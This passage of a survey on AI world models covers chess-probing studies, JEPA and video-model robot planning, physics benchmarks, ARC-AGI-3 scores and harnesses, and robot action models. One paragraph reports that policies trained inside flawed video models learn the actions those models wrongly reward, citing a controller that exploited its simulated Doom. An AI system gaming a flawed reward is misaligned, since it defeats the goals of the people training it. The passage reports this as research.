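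Many of the networks also became very unreliable once a game was longer than any in their training data, although the rules of chess stay the same. Game length should not affect a network that represents only the current position.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board state a probe can read from these networks has little effect on the moves they choose. In Othello, editing the network's internal representation of the board did change its moves. These findings may not conflict, because Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer and did not edit the representation, so the networks could have used a board representation in an earlier layer.

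### Learning that left undoes right

If a network misses general rules, one possible cause is the form of its training. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, tested this with artificial worlds made of numbered states and actions that lead from one to another. Their simplest example has four states, which can stand for a person facing north (0), east (1), south (2) or west (3). The actions are a quarter turn left and a quarter turn right. Suppose training covers every turn except one:

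| Facing | After a left turn | After a right turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (north) | 3 | 1 |
| 1 (east) | 0 | not shown |
| 2 (south) | 1 | 3 |
| 3 (west) | 2 | 0 |

The missing entry is 2. A left turn from 2 leads to 1, and a right turn undoes a left turn, so a right turn from 1 leads back to 2. In this small world, a network could also infer the answer from the order of the numbers. The main experiments prevented that by using 1,024 states in random order, so the network could fill a gap only by learning that the two actions are opposites.

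Detkov and Thomson compared two ways of training a network on the same paths. One path starts at 3 and turns left twice, through 2 to 1. In next-state training, the network first sees "3, left" and predicts 2. It then sees "3, left, 2, left" and predicts 1, which it can do by remembering what follows "2, left" and ignoring the rest. In compositional training, the second input is "3, left, left". This input omits 2, so the network has to work out that it has reached 2 and use that to predict 1. This presumably encourages it to represent a state it has reached in the same way as one it is given, so that what it learns about one also applies to the other.

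Networks given next-state training learned every transition they saw but did no better than chance on the missing ones. Increasing a network from 0.33 million to about 10 million parameters did not help. Their most common error was to confuse the two actions, which in the example would mean answering that a right turn from 1 leads to 0, when a left turn does. With compositional training, average accuracy on the missing transitions was 96% across three kinds of rule: actions that undo each other, actions whose order does not matter, and pairs of actions equivalent to a third. Neither method taught the networks that repeating an action enough times leads back to the start, as four left turns do.

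These missing transitions each needed only one step of inference. On an open floor, a step forward and a step right lead to the same place in either order. Suppose forward from point 1 leads to point 0, right from 0 leads to 2, and right from 1 leads to 3. Then forward from 3 must also lead to 2. Detkov and Thomson give this conclusion a proof depth of 1 because it follows directly from facts seen in training. A conclusion that depends on a depth-1 conclusion has a depth of 2, and so on. Training on paths of two actions gave an accuracy of 95% at depth 1, 49% at depth 2, 15% at depth 3 and 5% at depth 4. Training on paths of four actions raised accuracy at depth 2 to 95%, but accuracy on the deepest conclusions levelled off at roughly 20%.

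Compositional training also helped networks that learned from images of a simulated room. Their accuracy rose from 50% to 83% for movements that undo each other, and from 51% to 93% for movements whose order does not matter.

The researchers then fine-tuned language models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters on facts about 512 people with invented names. Some models learned from sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" and others from "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". When asked for Dana's grandparent, which no sentence had stated in that form, the first group was right about 1% of the time and the second 73%. Neither group learned to infer from "Dana's parent is Ines" that Ines's child is Dana. Parents in the data had 2.5 children on average, so a child of Dana's parent could also be Dana's sibling. In a small artificial world, giving each parent a 10% chance of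 a second child reduced accuracy from 99% to 63%.

### Marcus's criticism and current models

In June 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, argued that language models cannot build and maintain "adequate, interpretable, dynamically updated models of the world". His main illustration is chess, a good one because its rules are simple and appear in a great deal of text. One of his examples, a generated video in which a player slides an opponent's pawn sideways across several squares, is evidence about video generators, which the next section covers. In the same month ChatGPT lost to a 1979 chess program running on an emulated Atari console. IBM's *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess* describes how ChatGPT lost track of the pieces, but ChatGPT itself wrote that description, so it is weak evidence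 for the details.

Models still made illegal moves a year later. *ChessBench* (2026), a July summary of benchmark results by Claude.ai, gives an unspecified version of Anthropic's Claude Opus a legal-move rate of only 8%. The rate rose to 73% when the model received a list of the legal moves. The summary presents this as proof that the model fails to keep track of the board.

The comparison doesn't show that, because a model given a list of legal moves doesn't have to track the position or apply the rules to it, and removing either task could explain the improvement. Giving the model a diagram of the current position instead would separate the two effects. Even with the list, which let it choose a legal move without knowing the board, the model failed 27% of the time, so some of its errors must have another cause, such as a badly formatted answer. The result supports Marcus's observation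 that language models make illegal moves, but supports his explanation less clearly.

Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, a reply to an earlier version of the argument, argues that people do not have clean world models either. They have messy patterns of thought that come close to one when they work well, so on this view a ridiculous mistake does not prove that some separate faculty is missing. This is a good objection to treating world models as all or nothing, and the taxi networks support it, since they differed greatly in how well they handled detours. It is less convincing about chess, where a competent human player almost never makes an illegal move.

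Marcus also has several requirements for a world model, including that it be dynamically updated and interpretable. The Othello network meets the first of these much better than the second, since researchers needed two papers to learn how to read its representation of the board. The experiments in this section support Marcus mainly on robustness.

### How far small networks are evidence about frontier models

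Most of these experiments used networks with between a third of a million and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on one kind of data. They show that a network can perform its training task very accurately without having a general model of what lies behind the task. This applies to networks of any size, so high scores on familiar problems cannot settle whether a frontier system has such a model.

These results are much weaker evidence that frontier models fail in the same way. The orbit network had only coordinates to learn from, while a frontier model has also read physics textbooks that state the law of gravity. Its training data are also far more varied, and variety seems to have helped the taxi network that learned from random wandering. Size alone may not be enough. Qwen 1.5 110B has about a thousand times as many parameters as the orbit network, and it still treated equivalent sets of clues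 differently about half the time. But that model is from 2024, and direct tests of newer models are few and small. The ARC-AGI-3 games, described in a later section, are a better test because models have to discover the rules by playing.

Frontier models can also write out their reasoning, which the small networks could not do. Detkov and Thomson's networks had to reach a conclusion of depth 2 in a single answer, from facts stored in their parameters. A model that writes down the first conclusion can use it as a premise for the second, so each step has a depth of only 1. If its harness lets it run code, the model can also keep a chess position in a short program that checks each move. The program then takes the place of an internal board, provided the model recognises that it needs one.

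## Do video models learn how physical things behave?

The networks in the last section learned from chess moves, taxi directions and coordinates, in which someone had already picked out the facts that matter. A video of a cup sliding off a table shows how fast the cup moves and when it tips, but also irrelevant details such as the wallpaper pattern and the dust on the floor. Developers disagree about how much of this a network should have to predict.

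### Predicting images or predicting representations

One design generates the next frames, usually by diffusion. During training, an algorithm compresses a clip and adds random noise to it, and the network learns to recover the clean version, given the earlier frames and sometimes a text description. To make a new video, the network starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time until a plausible clip remains. That clip can then serve as the earlier frames for the next one. If the training data also record what a robot or player did at each moment, the network can learn which frames follow a given action, which makes it an action-conditioned video model.

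Nobody can predict where each piece of a broken cup will land. A network that minimises its average error over pixels produces a blur because it averages all the possible outcomes. A diffusion model avoids the blur by picking one possible outcome, but it still has to draw every piece, and much of its training goes into details that don't matter to someone trying to catch the cup.

Yann LeCun proposed an alternative in 2022, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder, E, turns video into a list of numbers, its representation. A predictor, P, receives the representation of the visible part of a video, x, and predicts the representation of a hidden part, y. Training reduces the error

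‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖₁

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. The network never draws a pixel. Because training adjusts the encoder as well as the predictor, the encoder can leave out whatever the predictor cannot predict. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, contrast the path of a moving object, which is predictable, with the exact position of each blade of grass in a field.

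With this objective alone, the encoder could get zero error by outputting the same numbers for every video, which would be useless. To prevent this collapse, Assran and colleagues compute E(y) with a second copy of the encoder. Its parameters are a running average of the first copy's, and the error does not adjust them directly.

Leaving out detail has drawbacks too. A film of water under the cup may be hard to predict but still affect whether the cup falls. A predictor that gives a single answer also cannot represent that the cup might either fall or stay. *VJEPA* (2026) proposes a version that predicts a probability distribution, though according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the evidence for it so far consists of theory and toy experiments. People also cannot check a predicted representation by looking at it, because it is a list of numbers. PAN 2, which a university institute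 in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026, is a compromise. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), it predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs the video, so that people can compare the prediction with what happens.

### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun left Meta to build world models at a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). AMI was valued at $3.5 billion in March (Bloomberg Government, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). At a conference in July, he explained why he considers large language models a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

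LeCun's argument starts with how children learn about the physical world. By watching and handling things, they learn that unsupported objects fall, mostly before they can talk. He has often claimed that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text, and nobody writes down most of what the child sees.

The next step in the argument is that the method behind language models will not work on the missing data. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token, but no network can list every possible next image. AMI says in a statement reposted in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026) that generative prediction has succeeded with language but works poorly on data from cameras and other sensors, because so much of that data is unpredictable. The last step is that an intelligent system has to predict the results of its actions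 and plan. Zidan and colleagues similarly think language models generally lack a persistent representation of the world's state and struggle to plan far ahead. If all this is right, more text and larger networks will not produce human-level intelligence.

A critic could accept that text leaves out a great deal but deny that the training method is the obstacle. The Othello network was trained only to predict moves, but it formed a representation of the board because that helped it predict them. A network trained to predict pixels may likewise form an abstract representation of a cup. Next-token prediction already gives a language model some practice at predicting the results of actions, and Zhu adds that training through interaction can strengthen what it learns. Tokens can also represent pieces of images and video, so developers can supply much of what text lacks while still using next-token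 prediction.

 

Both sides therefore want networks to learn from video, but they disagree about what the networks should predict. The taxi and orbit experiments support LeCun's doubt that accurate prediction guarantees a good model of what produces the data. But that doubt also applies to a JEPA, which learns by prediction too. Tests on robots are a better guide to what networks should predict than this general argument.

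### How V-JEPA 2 plans a movement

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's former laboratory at Meta published in 2025, learned in two stages. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder of up to 1 billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. They hid patches of each clip and had the network predict the patches' representations. This could teach it how things move, but not what a robot's commands do. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a teleoperated robot arm, along with the position of its hand and gripper in each frame.

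To set a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns this goal image and the current camera image into representations, z* and z. For each candidate movement, a, the predictor estimates the representation that would follow, and the planner looks for the movement with the smallest distance from the goal:

distance(a) = ‖P(z, s, a) − z*‖₁

Here s is the position of the robot's hand. Suppose a representation had only two numbers and the goal was (5, 2). A movement with the predicted result (4, 2) would be at a distance of 1 from the goal, and one with the predicted result (2, 3) at a distance of 4, so the planner would rank the first higher. The real representations in V-JEPA 2 have about 360,000 numbers. The planner samples 800 random movements, keeps the best ones, samples 800 more around those, and does this for 10 rounds. The robot carries out the resulting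 movement and then plans again from a new picture, as in model predictive control.

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with 10 attempts per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a robot controller that imitates demonstrations. The table gives the average success rates.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
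| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Oddly, the robot picked up and placed objects more reliably than it grasped them, probably because a person supplied two extra photographs for the longer task, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. The system switched from one photograph to the next on a fixed schedule, so people had done much of the long-range planning. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, because the network had to infer from the image which way the arm would move.

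The V-JEPA 2 team ran the same kind of planning with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, after fine-tuning it on robot data. In one laboratory, Cosmos succeeded at 80% of the reaching tasks but never at picking up and placing an object. It needed 4 minutes for each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, even though it considered only 80 candidates per round instead of 800. These results are good evidence that planning with representations takes less computation, but weaker evidence that predictions made with representations are more accurate, because Cosmos had far fewer candidates to choose from.

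### Larger and layered successors

Meta's successor to V-JEPA 2, which Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) describe in *RoboJEPA*, has a predictor of up to 8 billion parameters. It learned from about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Given only a photograph of the final result, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked up and placed one in 27%. V-JEPA 2 did far better at picking up and placing, but it also had photographs of intermediate steps, which made the task easier. The controller π0.5, which takes written instructions, succeeded in 5%, 0% and 53% of attempts at the same three tasks. Zholus and colleagues caution against comparing the two systems directly, because they were trained differently and received their goals in different forms.

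They also measured how the error of RoboJEPA's predictions falls with the amount of computation used in training, C:

error(C) = floor + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

The floor is the error that would remain no matter how much computation developers used, and A, α and γ are constants fitted to the results. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the two larger ones. The curve also put those two models near the floor, so more computation alone would help little. Training the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two helped more. It lowered the floor, and larger models became reliably better at moving around an obstacle in simulation. Even then, no model could push an object towards a target until training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly a hundred times what simple arm movements required.

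AMI has published a different extension, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which lists AMI as an affiliation for all five authors. It builds a hierarchy of predictors, as LeCun proposed in 2022. Each level predicts further ahead than the level below and sets it intermediate goals, so nobody has to supply extra photographs. Most earlier research by AMI's staff had ties to previous employers, according to French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026). That article counts RoboJEPA among AMI's work, but the RoboJEPA paper lists Meta's laboratory and says its first author did the work there.

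In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 18% of attempts with one level and 73% with three. The upper levels kept the robot's position but discarded the pose of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead. LeCun hoped for this kind of abstraction. In tasks that involved handling objects, however, the fastest and slowest parts of the scene changed at more similar speeds, and the upper levels discarded little. Discarding fast changes is also risky when a robot picks up a cup, because the moment its fingers touch the cup is brief but matters a great deal. On video of real robots, Zhang, Terver and colleagues compared the plans with recordings and did not carry them out.

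Errors also build up in models that predict representations. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) used R² to test three such models on a robot arm absent from their training data. An R² of 0 is no better than always guessing the average. From one step ahead to nine, the score for LeWM, the single-level model that H-JEPA extends, fell from 0.62 to 0.39. PLDM's score fell from 0.45 to about −6.3, and A-JEPA's fell only from 0.97 to 0.93.

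### Tests of physical accuracy

Tests of video generators have had similar results to tests of the orbit network. In 2024, Kang and colleagues trained generators on simulated clips of simple motion, including collisions between balls. The generated balls moved almost exactly as they should when their speeds and sizes were within the range of the training clips. Outside that range, the errors were far larger, and bigger networks did not remove them. The generators seemed to imitate the most similar training clip instead of applying a law of motion.

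Physics-IQ, a 2025 benchmark, tests video generators against films of real events, such as objects falling and liquids pouring. It gives each model the beginning of a film and compares the model's continuation with what actually happened. A score of 100 means that the generated video matches the film as closely as a second filming of the same experiment does. The best model scored below 30, and OpenAI's Sora scored near the bottom even though its videos were among the most realistic-looking.

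Scores have since risen a good deal. Inc. Russia reports that Odyssey-3, released in September 2026 by the Californian company Odyssey, averaged 63.37 over four runs on Physics-IQ Verified. The benchmark covers fluids, optics, solid objects, magnetism and heat. Odyssey also announced a score of 66.1, but that came from a single run, and the benchmark's rules require four. In that run, a selection method chose one of eight videos for each task. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the 2025 and 2026 figures come from different versions of the test. The score measures how closely the generated videos match real footage, not the percentage of experiments the model gets right.

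### Worlds that people can explore

Some video generators respond to a user in real time. When the user presses a key to walk forward or turn, the model generates the next frames from the key press and the recent frames. An ordinary video game stores a list of objects and their positions, but a typical generator has only the earlier frames. If a user looks away from a cup on a table and turns back after the frames showing it have dropped out of memory, the model has to generate the scene from scratch. Errors can also appear while the earlier frames are still in memory. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes a video in which a dog loses its collar as it runs behind a love seat, which then turns into a sofa.

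Google DeepMind said that the worlds generated by Genie 3, released in August 2025, stayed consistent for a few minutes and that the model's memory went back about a minute. Later systems have tried to improve on this. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that combines text, images, video and 3D inputs in a shared spatial context and generates up to a minute of video along a chosen camera path. World Labs claims that the video stays consistent in three dimensions with everything the model has seen. Odyssey-3 learned partly from game recordings that include the players' key presses and from physics simulators, which should help it connect actions with results.

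A generated world can be consistent without being physically accurate. A generated kitchen may keep every cup in place for an hour and still show a cup sliding twice as far as a real one would. The error hardly matters to someone exploring an imaginary place, but it matters a great deal to an engineer who wants to know whether a robot will drop the cup.

### Can a video model predict a robot's failures?

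Engineers would like to test robots inside action-conditioned video models, because tests on real robots are slow and need supervision. The robot's policy, the program that chooses its actions, receives a generated image and selects an action. The video model then generates the result, and the cycle repeats until the task succeeds or fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checked seven such models by running the same policies from the same starting positions in a reference environment, which was a conventional simulator for most tests and a real humanoid robot for some.

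Researchers compared how five robot policies ranked in video models and in a simulator on 20 simulated two-armed tasks. The correlation between success rates was 0.60 for the best video model and −0.31 for the worst, compared with 0.94 when the simulator was run again. The models did even worse at showing where a task went wrong, with correlations from −0.12 to 0.10, compared with 0.90 for the repeated simulation. When one policy had to arrange blocks by size, it failed to grasp the small block in 66% of simulated attempts. In one video model, this happened in 6% of attempts, and the policy failed mostly when placing a block.

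The researchers then looked for small changes in a scene that made a policy much less reliable. In one task, a policy had to adjust a bottle. In the simulator, it succeeded every time with the bottle turned to −60° and failed every time at −80°. Four of the seven video models predicted a higher success rate at −80° than at −60°, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. A generated video of the arm handling the bottle at −80° could look realistic, with correct shadows and a steady grip, and still be wrong about whether the policy would succeed.

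Across 60 such pairs of scenes, 95.2% of the models' predictions understated the change in the success rate. This is partly because the researchers chose pairs with large changes, and a model cannot overstate a fall from 100% to 0%. But the models also often got the direction of the change wrong. The best of them identified the less reliable scene in 69% of pairs when an object's position changed, 59% when its orientation changed and 76% when its size changed.

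One plausible cause is that people record robot demonstrations mainly to show a task done properly, so video models are trained on relatively few failures. The errors become more harmful if a policy learns inside the video model, because training favours whichever actions the model wrongly rewards. Suppose a fast grasp succeeds 40% of the time in reality and a careful one 80%, but in the video model they succeed 90% and 85% of the time. A policy trained there will learn the fast grasp and succeed in reality 40% of the time instead of 80%. If the model had overstated both rates by the same amount, the policy would still have learned the careful grasp. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller exploited the same kind of error when it learned to put out fireballs in its simulated *Doom*.

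## Can AI systems work out an unfamiliar environment by acting in it?

In the earlier experiments, every network had trained on the game, city or robot it was tested on, or on something close to it. A system in a new place has to find out how things work by trying them. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests this ability. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or what counts as winning.

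### Games without instructions

Each game shows a grid of 64×64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes between turns. Later levels combine rules introduced in earlier ones. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and assumed only basic notions, such as objects persisting, colliding and falling. They published 25 of the 135 games. The official scores come from 55 of the unpublished ones.

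Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. So its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

The scoring rewards players who need few actions. For each level that a system finishes,

level score = (min(1.15, h/a))²

where a is the number of actions it took and h is the median number among the people who finished that level. Thinking is free. A system that takes 20 actions where the median person took 10 gets 25% for the level. At 50 actions it would get 4%, and there the test stops it. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. Suppose a system matches the median on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and never finishes level 3. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25)/15,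 or 10%. Blind trial and error earns almost nothing under this formula, so a high score is good evidence that a system can predict what an action will do before taking it.

### One game, played badly and well

The public game cd82 shows a container and, in the top left corner, a target pattern. One key rotates the container and another dips it in paint. To win, the player has to reproduce the target in paint by rotating the container the right way and then dipping it.

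ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models failed to work out an unfamiliar game. By its fourth action, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotates a container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint. It never combined the two effects into a plan, and scored 0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the game as a sand simulation or as Flood-It, a colour-filling puzzle.

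In the 160 recordings that ARC Prize examined, models most often failed by noticing a local effect without turning it into a rule they could use. Models also won levels while misunderstanding how the game worked. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions, although it wrote in its reasoning that clicking teleported its character. The second level required matching and pushing shapes, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

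In July, OpenAI released a video of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, playing cd82 with two harnesses. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With OpenAI's own harness, Sol finished all six levels.

### What the official harness threw away

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's confusion to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each turn from a record of its moves and any brief notes in its replies. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. Each picture of the grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the record had room for about 40 of them. A model that hadn't written down what a key did on its fourth action could have lost that information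 by its fiftieth.

OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises an overlong conversation instead of deleting the start. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Some of the failures ARC Prize had attributed to poor world models may therefore have been failures of memory.

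ARC Prize used a simple harness because people can build so much of the solution into a harness that the score no longer measures the model. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another. However, a harness that discards a model's reasoning after every move makes the comparison with people less fair, because the human testers did not forget theirs. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, told The Decoder that he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that are available to every customer. That distinction seems sensible, though scores obtained with different companies' settings are harder to compare.

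### From 0.5% to 99.9%

ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own system for managing memory. All scores below are for the semi-private games.

| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
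| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The first figure, 0.50%, is a revised score. At the launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25% for Opus 4.6 and put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37%. In April, ARC Prize changed the human baseline from the second-best player to the median one (*ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026), which made the test slightly easier. A system would get roughly 0.50% by finishing only the first level of four to six of the 55 games at human speed. Opus 5's score may understate what it can do, since ARC Prize had time to test it at only one reasoning setting (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

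The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's memory system cannot explain this very large gain, because the Standard harness does not use it. Astra scored 62.7% when it had to decide for itself what to write down, and 99.9% with the kind of memory that OpenAI designed for it, which is closer to how customers would use it.

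The results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also suggest that the Standard score depends heavily on note-taking. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning off but only 17.5% with a little reasoning. A plausible explanation is that a model without private reasoning works things out in its visible replies, which the harness keeps, whereas a model with some private reasoning works them out there, and the harness discards that reasoning. On the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored above 96% at every setting.

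At its highest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. But Astra's best Standard run cost about $475 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt plus a $5 bonus for each game they finished.

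### The notes as a world model

Astra's notes are more informative about world models than its score. One note, from the game wa30, reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". It records the player's position, what they are carrying and which way they are facing, which together are the state in the sense used here. Other notes list sequences of moves in a shorthand Astra made up for the game.

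ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then extended it to cover combat and moving patrols. Another program compared the predictions with what happened on the screen. The code is an explicit world model, much like the one in the cup example, except that Astra built it during the game. This is also strong evidence against the view that language models can only retrieve what they have memorised, because the designers tried to make every game unlike existing ones.

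The evidence would be weaker if developers had trained their models on many similar games. ARC Prize thinks something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, because Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour code for them although the prompt had not mentioned it. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones by design, which makes such training less useful but does not rule it out. Astra can evidently learn new games of this type, but how it would cope with a very different kind of environment is less certain.

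### A theorem about general agents

Few systems leave such readable notes, but Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all of them visible to the agent, and with transition probabilities that stay the same over time. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then work out an estimate p̂ of each transition probability p, with an error of at most

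|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices. Suppose a push brings the cup within reach with a probability p that only the agent has learned. The agent can succeed by getting either at most k good pushes out of 100 or more than k, and its first move shows which it is aiming for. When k is small, a competent agent will aim for more than k. If it switches to aiming for at most k once k reaches about 30, then p must be about 30%, so the agent's choices reveal its model.

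The model can be recovered more precisely from an agent that can handle longer goals. If the agent is optimal and a transition has a probability of 50%, the error in the estimate of that probability is at most 0.10 when n is 51 and at most 0.05 when n is 201. The theorem gives no such guarantee for agents that can manage only single-step goals.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent plans with the model, or where in a network the model is located. Its central condition, that the agent must do well on every goal up to the given length, is very demanding. The taxi network had an incoherent map, but it isn't a counterexample, because it failed on detours and so didn't meet the condition. Astra's score doesn't meet it either, since each level has only one goal. The theorem doesn't imply that an agent that fails at a task has a poor model, so a robot that drops a cup may still have an excellent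 model of cups.

### Language models as simulators

A more direct test is to ask a language model what will happen after an action. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Word to World*, trained language models to simulate five text environments, including WebShop, an imitation online shop. With enough training, the models tracked each environment's state coherently and improved predictably with more data and parameters. The simulators also helped agents. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did 5.5% better on WebShop when a simulator checked its actions first. These benefits depended on the environment's complexity and on whether the training data covered enough kinds of behaviour, as with the taxi network that learned from random wandering.

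*LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, but Rigorous Evaluations Are Needed* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini across 31 text environments. It found that the models' success depended largely on a few critical steps and much less on the total number of steps. A simulator that is right 99% of the time may therefore be useless if its errors fall on those critical steps.

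Newer open models can also simulate environments for training other agents. In *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, Deshpande (2026) trained small agents on simulated experience and tested them in three environments that were new to the simulator. The largest gain was 47 percentage points. Deshpande argues that ordinary language models make poor simulators because they write from left to right, while the parts of a state depend on one another in every direction. Masked diffusion models can fill in blanks in any order, and in his tests, those with 8 billion parameters did better than ordinary models several times larger. Part of his comparison measures how closely the wording matches the real output, so a simulated shop could score well even if it got the price wrong. Deshpande works for Patronus AI, a company that sells AI evaluation tools.

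### Mazes in two formats

A model's performance can also depend heavily on how the prompt describes the environment. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat, all small or low-cost models, on mazes. Gemini solved 80–86% of mazes between 5×5 and 7×7 cells when the prompt listed which cells were connected, but 16–34% when the prompt showed the maze as a grid.

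The paper concludes that these models lack robust spatial world models. The result does show that they could not reliably turn one description of a maze into the other. But the two versions differ in difficulty as well as format, because a list of connections gives the model information it would otherwise have to read from the picture. Not all language models have this weakness. ARC-AGI-3 supplies its 64×64 grids as text, and Opus 5 and Astra did well on many of them.

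### From a grid to a kitchen

ARC Prize warns that its games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The games' rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. A robot is rarely in exactly the same state twice, and small differences in how it grips a cup can change the result.

The designers also wanted to test reasoning instead of perception or reflexes. The model receives every cell's colour as an exact symbol, and the game pauses until the model acts, however long that takes. A robot has neither advantage, so perfect play in ARC-AGI-3 would not show that a system can locate a cup accurately or react to it in time.

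Some evidence comes from less tidy games. Ethan Mollick showed GPT-5.6 Sol winning a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The model played through an ordinary computer interface and had to deal with chance. But a single demonstration doesn't give a success rate, and the game still waited for each move.

The ability to form a hypothesis, test it and use the result in a plan probably does carry over. A model that can do this in a new game could help a robot work out which drawer holds the cups. A later section covers experiments in which language models search physical scenes. Learning by trial is much riskier for a robot, however. ARC-AGI-3 lets a player undo a move or restart a level, and Richens and colleagues assume that an agent can always return to an earlier state. A robot can't undo breaking a cup, which is one reason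 developers first train robots on recordings of people doing the task.

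## How are robots trained on data, and how well do they cope with new places?

A robot reaching for a cup needs new motor commands many times a second. Engineers can't write rules in advance for every cup, shelf and kitchen, so most developers now train a neural network on recordings of tasks being done. They usually use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot movements.

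### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

A well-known example is π0.5, which the Californian start-up Physical Intelligence released in April 2025. Its largest part is a network already trained on images and text from the web. This network converts patches of the camera images and the words of an instruction, such as "clean the kitchen", into lists of numbers and processes them together. It then writes an instruction for a smaller step, such as "pick up the cup". A smaller network, the action module, uses the larger network's activations to produce 50 sets of joint commands, which cover the next second. The robot carries out these commands, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

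The action module begins with random numbers and refines them, by a method called flow matching. In training, an algorithm mixes a demonstrated movement, a, with random noise, ε:

x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the mixture is real movement. The module receives x, τ and the information about the scene, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. In use, it starts from pure noise and takes about ten steps in the predicted direction. If one joint command starts at −0.8 and the right value is 0.4, the direction is 1.2 and each of ten steps adds 0.12.

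As in the video generators, starting from noise lets the network produce one good answer instead of averaging several. For example, people pick up a cup by the handle or the rim, and different starting noise can lead the network to either grip.

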